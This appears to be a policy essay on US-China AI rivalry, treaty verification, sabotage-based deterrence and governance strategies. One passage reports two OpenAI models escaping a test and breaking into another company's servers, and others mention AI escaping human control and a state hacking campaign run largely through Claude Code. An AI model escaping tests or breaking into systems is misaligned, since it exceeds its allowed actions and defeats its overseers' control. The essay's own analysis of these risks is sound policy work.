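Kyle Chan says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Chan told a House committee in April that these policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving many industries and services. The 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative focus on putting AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government.

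Lohn said much the same that month to a commission that advises Congress. In his account, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is trying to get its models widely used by offering free ones that are good enough for many purposes. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that China shares the American fixation on the cutting edge.

Beijing's concern with control also limits its pursuit of the frontier. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials want AI use they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, calls the AI race inseparable from preserving the Party's control. China blocks American AI services, even though its scientists and programmers would benefit from them. It has also discouraged companies from buying American chips that Washington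 would allow them to have.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's new national venture capital fund has $138 billion, and one of its main targets is robotics. Even if the fund spent all of it on frontier models in one year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies planned for 2026.

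But low spending is weak evidence that a country doesn't want the frontier when it can't buy the chips. Chan attributes China's approach to shortages of compute and capital as well as to policy. These are hard to separate, because a country that can't get enough chips has an obvious reason to play down their importance. For example, in a June article in *Red Flag Manuscript*, a Party magazine, Yang Jianlei calls AI a "production tool" and hopes that foreign restrictions will free China from the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity. But Yang also complains about the shortage of advanced training chips and says China must work out how to move from following to leading.

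### Would the frontier be worth as much as Anthropic thinks?

How much Beijing should want frontier AI depends on what it would gain. Anthropic's May paper says that a government could field a new military capability, such as better autonomous targeting, "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in his ChinAI newsletter (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*). He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mattered mostly in communications, transport and logistics.

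Ding also rejects Anthropic's view that China would put AI to use faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, and he finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between industry and the military. This also complicates Chan and Lohn's account, because China may care most about adoption and still be worse at it.

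Ding's argument about timing is less convincing. He mocks forecasters who always put AGI two years away, and notes that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 before Anthropic's paper moved the date to 2028. A slip of a year or two doesn't show that the technology is decades off. Ding accepts that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it improves itself, but he cites an OpenAI project in which three engineers had AI write all the code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after it. An army would surely have more trouble adjusting than three engineers, but a laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for an army or a factory to change. If the advantage comes from faster research, Beijing has more reason to want the frontier than the history of electricity suggests.

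### Laboratories, chips and the military

DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. By late 2026, some Chinese laboratories were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

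The state's most determined effort is in semiconductors. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American controls. Chinese companies supplied nearly 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market before 2023. The same factory can make chips for hospitals or for a giant training run, so the effort doesn't show what Beijing wants the chips for. But even if Beijing cares mainly about self-reliance, it is also building what it would need for a race.

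China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets and had broken into roughly four of them (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). The group evidently valued a frontier model, but it used an American one rather than wait for China to build its own.

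State media sound more competitive than the "AI Plus" plans. In September the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, promoted an article on AI in scientific research by asking how China could achieve "asymmetric" overtaking in science and technology. In the state-run Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) boasted that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-source model in the world. Boasting about a model's size suggests that adoption is not all that counts.

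In November *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The journal also publishes people who disagree, including the philosopher Zhou Guoping, who in a 16 November essay described AI as a machine that can't produce revolutionary ideas and said he saw no sign that it will become conscious.

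Someone in the leadership may well have started to take self-improving AI seriously. That could lead Beijing either to race harder or to seek limits, and it isn't clear from the articles which.

### What China says about limits

China's official position is that governments should regulate AI while continuing to develop it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg describe the proposals as familiar ones about international cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks. They see the organisation as a rival to the British and American AI safety institutes, in which Beijing would set the rules. (They want to deny China as much AI technology as possible, and they acknowledge that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing this account.)

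They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because a country that is behind gains when others slow down. They offer no direct evidence of a plan to cheat, but their point about incentives is fair. China's proposal for an organisation is poor evidence of what Beijing wants, because a government racing as fast as it could might make the same proposal as one that mainly wanted safe AI in its hospitals.

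Xi Jinping struck the same balance at the World AI Conference in July 2026, calling for innovation through openness and for AI that stays "safe and controllable". A week later, OpenAI's account of how two of its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers prompted a commentary on the *Qiushi* website. In it, Zhong Yan wanted leading companies to be cautious and to set clear limits on what AI agents may do, but insisted that the answer to such risks was faster governance, not refusing to develop AI.

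Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay on pacing by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Commerce Ministry also replied, calling the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". This seems to be a mistake, because the ministry used almost the same words about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared (People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

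Chinese critics objected less to pacing than to the terms. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's May paper, saying it should have called for dialogue (*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, 2026). A column listed on China Daily's *Columnists* page responded to the American call for pacing by saying that AI "needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes".

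### Does each side race because it expects the other to?

According to one argument, assuming that China will race helps to make it a determined rival. American leaders who assume this speed up their own AI development and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders then conclude that they need their own frontier AI, and American leaders take that response as proof that they were right.

There is some evidence that American controls strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing already had ambitious plans for the industry by 2014, but Chan says the controls imposed between the first Trump administration and 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the government and made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, says each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it.

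American companies also add to the Chinese government's interest in frontier AI. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes Chinese commentators who say companies such as Anthropic stress national security to show how important they are, which strengthens the state's claim to control them. Chinese officials can read the companies' warnings and conclude that they can't leave the technology to the Americans.

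A simple game shows when this argument works. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States, with China's payoffs the mirror image:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Both countries would prefer mutual restraint, but mistrust alone can cause a race here because each will race unless it is fairly confident that the other will hold back.

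Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever China does, and reassurance doesn't help. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies this second game. Bauschard gives a reason to doubt it. He points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, but when discussing China assumes that AI will obey whichever government has it. If the winner might lose control of its own AI, winning alone is worth much less.

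Fear could also produce something worse than a race. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. A big American lead might make China think it had little time left to act.

The self-fulfilling argument leaves out commercial competition, though. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry, and so would Alibaba and Moonshot if the United States had none. Better relations between the two governments might remove the case for a crash programme, but the companies would still try to build better models.

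### Why plan for what China could do?

Governments can change their minds much faster than they can build chip factories or secure laboratories. Stalin made the atomic bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. If Beijing made a similar decision next year, the United States couldn't have SL5 security ready in a month.

China could also move quickly with the chips it already has. The lag formula used earlier for chip controls assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training run. Suppose that four Chinese companies now have equal shares of the country's training chips, and that Beijing gives all of them to one project. Its largest run could be four times bigger:

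months gained = 12 × ln(4) / ln(13) = about 6.5

That nearly equals China's average lag of seven months. The real gain would be smaller, because chips of different makes in different cities work badly together and a project near the frontier has less to copy. The US government could also pool its companies' chips. Still, the example suggests that a change in the Chinese government's intent could matter within a year, even without new factories.

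Dodge and Hochberg go further and consider China's hostile intentions clear. They want the United States to limit China's capabilities without seeking its cooperation. But uncertainty about China's intentions is enough reason to plan for what it could do, whether or not it has decided to do it.

Planning for China's capacity has a downside if the plans change what China wants. Better security at American laboratories gives Beijing little new reason to race, while cutting off its chips gives it an obvious one. The argument for planning this way therefore supports hardening laboratories more clearly than it supports every measure that would weaken China.

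### What would show that Beijing had decided to race?

Some observations would fit one account of Beijing's aims better than the other:

| What to watch | If adoption and control come first | If Beijing is racing for the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Many companies use them, largely to serve customers | One or two projects get most of them for training |
| State money | Robots, factories and public services | Frontier laboratories, with guaranteed compute |
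| Best models | Companies publish or sell them | The state keeps them secret |
| Researchers | They travel and publish | Officials restrict both |
| An American slowdown | Beijing keeps its pace or eases off | Beijing speeds up to overtake |

Secrecy is an ambiguous sign of how much Beijing wants frontier AI, because the government might keep a model private for fear that criminals would misuse it. Refusing American chips is also ambiguous, because a patient government might accept a few years of slower progress to avoid depending on its rival later.

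How China allocates its chips is probably the best indicator of whether its government wants frontier AI. A frontier training run would take most of Huawei's output for the year, and using AI in schools and hospitals would not require putting that many chips into one project. Alibaba's and Tencent's customers would also notice if the companies lost much of their computing capacity.

China's response to an American slowdown would reveal even more, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead to see it.

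## Could states be held back by agreement or by force?

An agreement could probably hold back the United States and China for some years, but only if each wanted it enough to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Neither government is close to that. Force looks less likely to work. Repeated attacks have delayed Iran's nuclear programme without settling the problem, and Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

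### What a treaty would have to limit

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving today's AI in use.

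Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is severe, since the largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times as many operations and DeepSeek's R1 used about four times as many.

Governments would also have to find and register their AI chips. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 35% utilisation they would take three weeks to perform 10²² operations but nearly six years to perform 10²⁴, so an unregistered group of that size couldn't do much harm on its own.

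A limit on compute isn't enough if methods keep improving, so the draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, which would have to cover all other states too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. The agreement would therefore depend on force as well as consent. States that stayed outside would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally action to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their projects.

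Scher and colleagues accept that under the proposal the United States would lose its lead, everyone would miss out on the benefits of better AI, and inspections could leak secrets. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

### How each side could check on the other

Verification would start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a state that cheated could spread training over many sites. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, count existing ones and install cameras to check that none were removed.

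They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could re-run a sample to check that the log was accurate. The site would pass if the unexplained hours were too few for a banned run. This test is demanding with a cap this low, because a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 800,000 chip-hours on H100s, while a site with 10,000 of them has 88 million chip-hours a year. Inspectors would need to account for more than 99% of the site's chip-hours for the year to rule out a single banned run.

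Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself, whereas chips used to answer users' questions send out only text. A cap on outgoing data would slow these exchanges, just as it slows the theft of weights. Developers have found ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which is one reason a treaty might ban research on decentralised training.

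| Method | What it could show | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Whether registered chips stay where they should | Yes, if governments allow access |
| Tracking from the factory | Where new chips go | Largely, with the chipmakers' help |
| Location checks by the chips themselves | Whether a chip has moved | Not against a state, until chips resist tampering better |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips can't train together | Probably, with small changes to existing equipment |
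| Re-running logged work | Whether a site's log is honest | No, both sides would need a data centre they trusted |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip is computing | No, one design needed up to two years of work as of 2024 |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Yes |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Yes |

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of methods for verifying an agreement needed years of research before they could be used. But they argue that giving inspectors more access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a government that let inspectors examine its computers in person wouldn't have to wait for a tamper-proof chip.

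Allowing inspections is a lot to ask of two governments that spy on each other. Inspectors in an American data centre might learn how a laboratory trains its models, and the tighter security that laboratories need against theft would make it harder to admit outsiders. But that security could also help inspectors, because if a site can stop model weights from leaving, they know that every copy of the model is inside and can monitor it there.

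### How large a project could a state hide?

The length of a secret training run depends on how many chips a state can keep off the register. By the formula used earlier for training runs, at 35% utilisation and with 1.4 kilowatts per chip to cover servers and cooling, the figures are:

| Hidden H100s | Power needed | Time for 10²⁴ operations (the cap) | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ (the largest runs of 2025) |
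|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 33 days | 11 months | 46 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 33 days | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 8 hours | 3 days | 5.5 months |

Satellites would have a good chance of finding the largest of these projects, which would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. The smallest would fit in an ordinary factory. The middle project, with ten thousand chips, is the hard case. That is fewer chips than prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro smuggling case, and little more than 1% of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Even a register that covered 99% of China's chips could miss a project of that size.

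Such a project could exceed the treaty's cap in days, but it couldn't train a model like the best of 2025 from scratch quickly enough to be useful. So at first, a treaty with good but imperfect inspections would keep a cheater well behind the frontier.

Better methods would reduce that margin. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, after about two and a half years 10,000 hidden chips could train a model matching the best of 2025 in 100 days. The largest group of chips allowed without monitoring would have to shrink from 16 to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once.

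A state that cheated could also keep a model trained before the treaty and improve it, or have it do research. On the assumptions used earlier for a stolen model, 10,000 chips could run about 300 copies, which together could handle some 15,000 tasks at a time. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would mean more intrusive inspections. As of late 2026 that point looks very near, so their 2025 design may already be too permissive.

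### Can anyone police research?

Hiding research is easier than hiding a training run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

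But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. It would also need skilled people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when some disappear from public life.

He lists 28 ways to check or reinforce compliance. To detect secret projects, he gives top priority to whistleblowers, and would offer them money and asylum for their families. The American financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At known laboratories, he suggests using AI systems to review code for banned work and stationing resident auditors, like the inspectors the United States has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test models for improvements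 that the declared training doesn't explain.

Suppose a secret project employs 500 people and each has a 0.1% chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within three years is 78% (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰). The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on this kind of figure, since it was far larger, yet the West got its first senior defector only after 14 years. People in a police state may be much less willing to talk, and they may all be unwilling for the same reason.

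Even so, a ban could slow research that it couldn't detect, because laboratories would lose their investors and most researchers wouldn't want to risk prison. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress in methods also slowed to a tenth of its earlier rate, the 10,000 hidden chips would take about 25 years instead of two and a half to match the best of 2025. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and AI can now do some of it. But a partly effective ban could still allow a treaty to last years longer.

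Automating AI research makes this harder to judge. An AI system that does research takes minutes to copy and is far easier to hide than a human researcher, though Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

### How would the agreement end?

A government deciding whether to sign an agreement will want to know how it can leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to end once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered withdrawal by a single member.

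He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

Four months gives much less protection against a member that already has its chips in place. The MIRI draft would keep existing data centres running under supervision, so the United States could begin a huge training run on the day its notice expired. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their chips and chip factories instead. Anyone who broke the agreement might then need a decade to rebuild, but few governments would accept those terms.

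Leaving the chips in place also preserves the American advantage. With nine times as much compute, the United States would be about ten months ahead if both sides abandoned the treaty at the same time, by the lag formula used earlier for chip controls (12 × ln(9) / ln(13)). China could reasonably conclude that such a treaty would keep it in second place.

### Would China sign?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

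The most obvious things to throttle are chips, chipmaking machines and rented compute. An example with invented numbers shows how the threat could work. Suppose China is some months behind with a chance of catching up, and values that position at 6. Throttling would leave it 18 months behind, which it values at 3. It values a deal that freezes today's gap at 5, so without a threat it will refuse. If it sees a chance *p* that refusing will lead to throttling, refusing is worth 6 − 3*p*, and the deal is the better choice once *p* is above one third. An offer that let China draw level might be worth 7, and China would accept it without a threat.

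The threat works only if China also believes that signing would end the throttling, which is doubtful at the moment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Washington means to stay ahead whatever China does, China gains little by agreeing to slow down. Congress is also considering writing a ban on chip sales into law, which would be harder for a president to lift as part of a deal than a rule the Commerce Department can withdraw.

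China could threaten to withhold rare earths in return, and American leverage will weaken if Chinese factories learn to mass-produce good chips and memory. Goldstein and Salib's strategy therefore makes most sense in the next few years, while the United States can withhold something China can't replace.

Chinese officials may not trust the example of US-Soviet nuclear coordination that Americans like to cite. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build that coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

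### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have held talks on AI, but the talks haven't addressed the speed of its development. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

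Few observers expected much from Xi's visit to Washington in September. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its worst risks. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, called the summit a possible "fatal blunder" that put ceremony ahead of action.

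Bessent has since said that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a warning could matter if an AI system escaped control or launched an attack that looked like a government's work, but the channel doesn't restrict what either country builds.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. Trump also said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he spoke out against strong regulation of AI. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier.

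The military promise would be very hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that a drone has a button for a human operator, but not that anyone would use it in a war. Still, neither side loses much by making the promise, and officials who have practised on easy subjects may be readier for hard ones. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Deterrence by sabotage

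If governments won't agree to stop, each could try to stop the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

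Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's rush towards superintelligence because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including itself. Either fear could lead the state to sabotage the project. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to begin. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are vulnerable.

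The process starts with spies and hackers watching rival laboratories for signs of a bid for dominance. Governments also need red lines, so that each knows what would provoke an attack. A natural candidate is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI systems taking over AI research and improving themselves with little human involvement.

A state that saw a rival cross the line could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or having an insider damage equipment. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, then to missiles, and then to threats against other things the rival values. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

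Detection is a weak point. Satellite images can't show whether people or AI systems are doing the research at a laboratory. For now, poor security at American laboratories makes it easier for China to find out. SL5 security would protect a model from theft, but it would also stop a rival from reassuring itself by spying, and it would make quiet sabotage harder. Governments that wanted both strong security and stable deterrence would need to replace spying with some agreed form of inspection.

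Red lines are also hard to draw when AI takes over research gradually. In late 2026 AI does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, and no single day stands out as the one on which a rival should have attacked. If the line is vague, one government may cross it without realising, or another may put off responding until it is too late. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, has argued for clearer and earlier red lines.

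Then there is the question of how much an attack would achieve. A laboratory regularly saves copies of a model during training, so an attack that it notices at once may cost it only days of work. Physical destruction lasts longer, but the lag formula suggests that an attacker would have to destroy most of the victim's compute:

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay, if the victim can't replace it |
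|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month |
| 50% | 3 months |
| 90% | 11 months |

China would have to destroy nearly 90% of American compute just to bring it down to China's own level. That would mean attacking many sites across the United States, most of them in commercial use, and no government would regard that as limited sabotage.

Critics see escalation as the most serious problem. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack a nuclear power first, in peacetime, because of something a laboratory might be about to invent. Such a threat is hard to believe, and acting on it could start a war worse than whatever it prevented. A state that expected sabotage might also hide or disperse its chips, or hurry to finish before the attack.

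Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence can work without perfect information, because a government considering a dash for superintelligence has to allow for its rival finding out. They add that the alternatives have drawbacks, since an unrestrained race carries its own risk of war and a verified treaty may take too long. The original paper also addresses the point about delay, saying that a state can repeat its sabotage and escalate if the first attempt fails.

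These replies are more convincing about a slow, visible project than a fast, secret one. MAIM probably describes part of the present situation, since neither government can assume it could build something overwhelming without the other responding. That may make both more cautious. But MAIM is a much weaker basis for keeping a major state from frontier AI for years, because the attacker would have to strike a nuclear power repeatedly and judge the timing correctly each time.

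### What attacks on Iran's nuclear programme achieved

Iran is the best test of whether sabotage can stop a state that is determined to keep a technology programme, because its enemies tried nearly every step on the ladder. They also tried an agreement.

| Year | Event | Estimated effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm damages centrifuges at Natanz | From almost no delay to about two years | Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013 |
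| 2015 | Iran accepts limits and inspections in a deal with six powers | Time to make material for one bomb rises from two or three months to about a year | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
| April 2021 | An explosion cuts the power at Natanz | About nine months, by early estimates | Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet, within days |
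| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb the main nuclear sites | From a few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for sabotaging a training run. It reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick, and changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the site. American officials claimed a delay of up to two years, but the researcher Ivanka Barzashka found little evidence of a lasting effect and thought the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant.

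The worm also escaped and infected about 100,000 computers, so anyone could study its code. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on American banks and for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. These attacks didn't lead to war, which supports the view that states can exchange cyberattacks without losing control.

The bombing did more visible damage. In June 2025 Israel struck Iranian sites for 12 days, and American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, a plant deep inside a mountain, and on Natanz. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

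Whether Iran could be kept from nuclear weapons remained an open question. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, and in Shenzhen that November Trump still told Xi that "Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also discussed restoring normal oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, off Iran's coast.

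The nuclear agreement with Iran did better than any of the attacks while it lasted. It removed about two thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium, and inspectors could confirm the reductions. But it held only until an American president decided to leave, and Chinese negotiators have surely noticed that.

Data centres would be easier to destroy than Fordow, since they stand above ground and need a constant supply of power and cooling. A year's delay would also matter more in AI, because the frontier moves fast. But an attacker can't bomb every copy of a file, and attacking China would risk nuclear war. Force is more plausible against a smaller state without nuclear weapons that had defied an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though Iran's example suggests that even then the attacks would have to be repeated.

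Force can also make agreement harder. Iran had declared its main enrichment sites to international inspectors, and after the bombing its officials accused the inspectors' agency of preparing the way for the attack. An AI treaty would require China to register the location of every large group of chips, and Chinese generals would see that the register could also be used to choose targets.

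## How does the answer change which governance strategy makes sense?

Racing for a lead makes most sense against a rival that can build frontier AI but can't steal it. If the rival can steal each new model, the leader's speed mostly helps the rival. If the rival can neither build nor steal, it gives the leader no reason to hurry. Politicians who say that the United States must race because nobody can stop China seldom say which of these kinds of rival they think China is.

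### Building and stealing, taken together

If building frontier AI "unaided" means using neither American chips nor American secrets, the leader's position depends on which of these a rival can get.

| | Rivals can't steal it | Rivals can steal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't build it unaided** | The leader keeps its lead while its controls hold | Rivals advance only as fast as the leader does |
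| **Rivals can build it unaided** | The leader keeps a limited lead | The lead may vanish at any time, and rivals can carry on without the leader |

The next table compares how well seven strategies might work against each kind of rival. Denial means withholding chips and the machines that make them. Secrecy includes government-run security of the kind Nevo proposes. Pacing here means slowing down without the rival's agreement. Deterrence means threatening sabotage or other punishment, and resilience means preparing society for wide access to dangerous capabilities.

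| Strategy | Rival can do neither | Rival can only steal | Rival can only build | Rival can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Strong, since it keeps the rival out | Limits how many copies the rival can run | Delays the rival and limits its scale | Mostly limits scale |
| Secrecy and government-run security | Keeps the rival from stealing | Strongest, since it closes the only route | Keeps the rival from stealing | Protects the lead but can't stop the rival's own research |
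| Racing for a lead | Unnecessary | Self-defeating | Strongest | Weak until security improves |
| Pacing | Cheap | Cheap, since the rival slows down too | Uses up the lead | Risky for more than a short time |
| Mutual agreement | Optional | Less useful than security | Useful before the lead runs out | Strongest |
| Deterrence | Little to deter | Has to punish theft, which is hard to prove | Has to threaten the rival's data centres | Has to do both |
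| Resilience | Useful against criminals and accidents | Urgent, since a theft may come at any time | Has to be ready when the rival catches up | Most urgent |

In the column for a rival that can only steal, the rival gets all its progress from the leader. If American laboratories double their speed, the rival's speed doubles too, and if they slow down, so does the rival. A rival that can only build makes progress independently, so each month of extra American progress adds to the lead and each month of delay reduces it.

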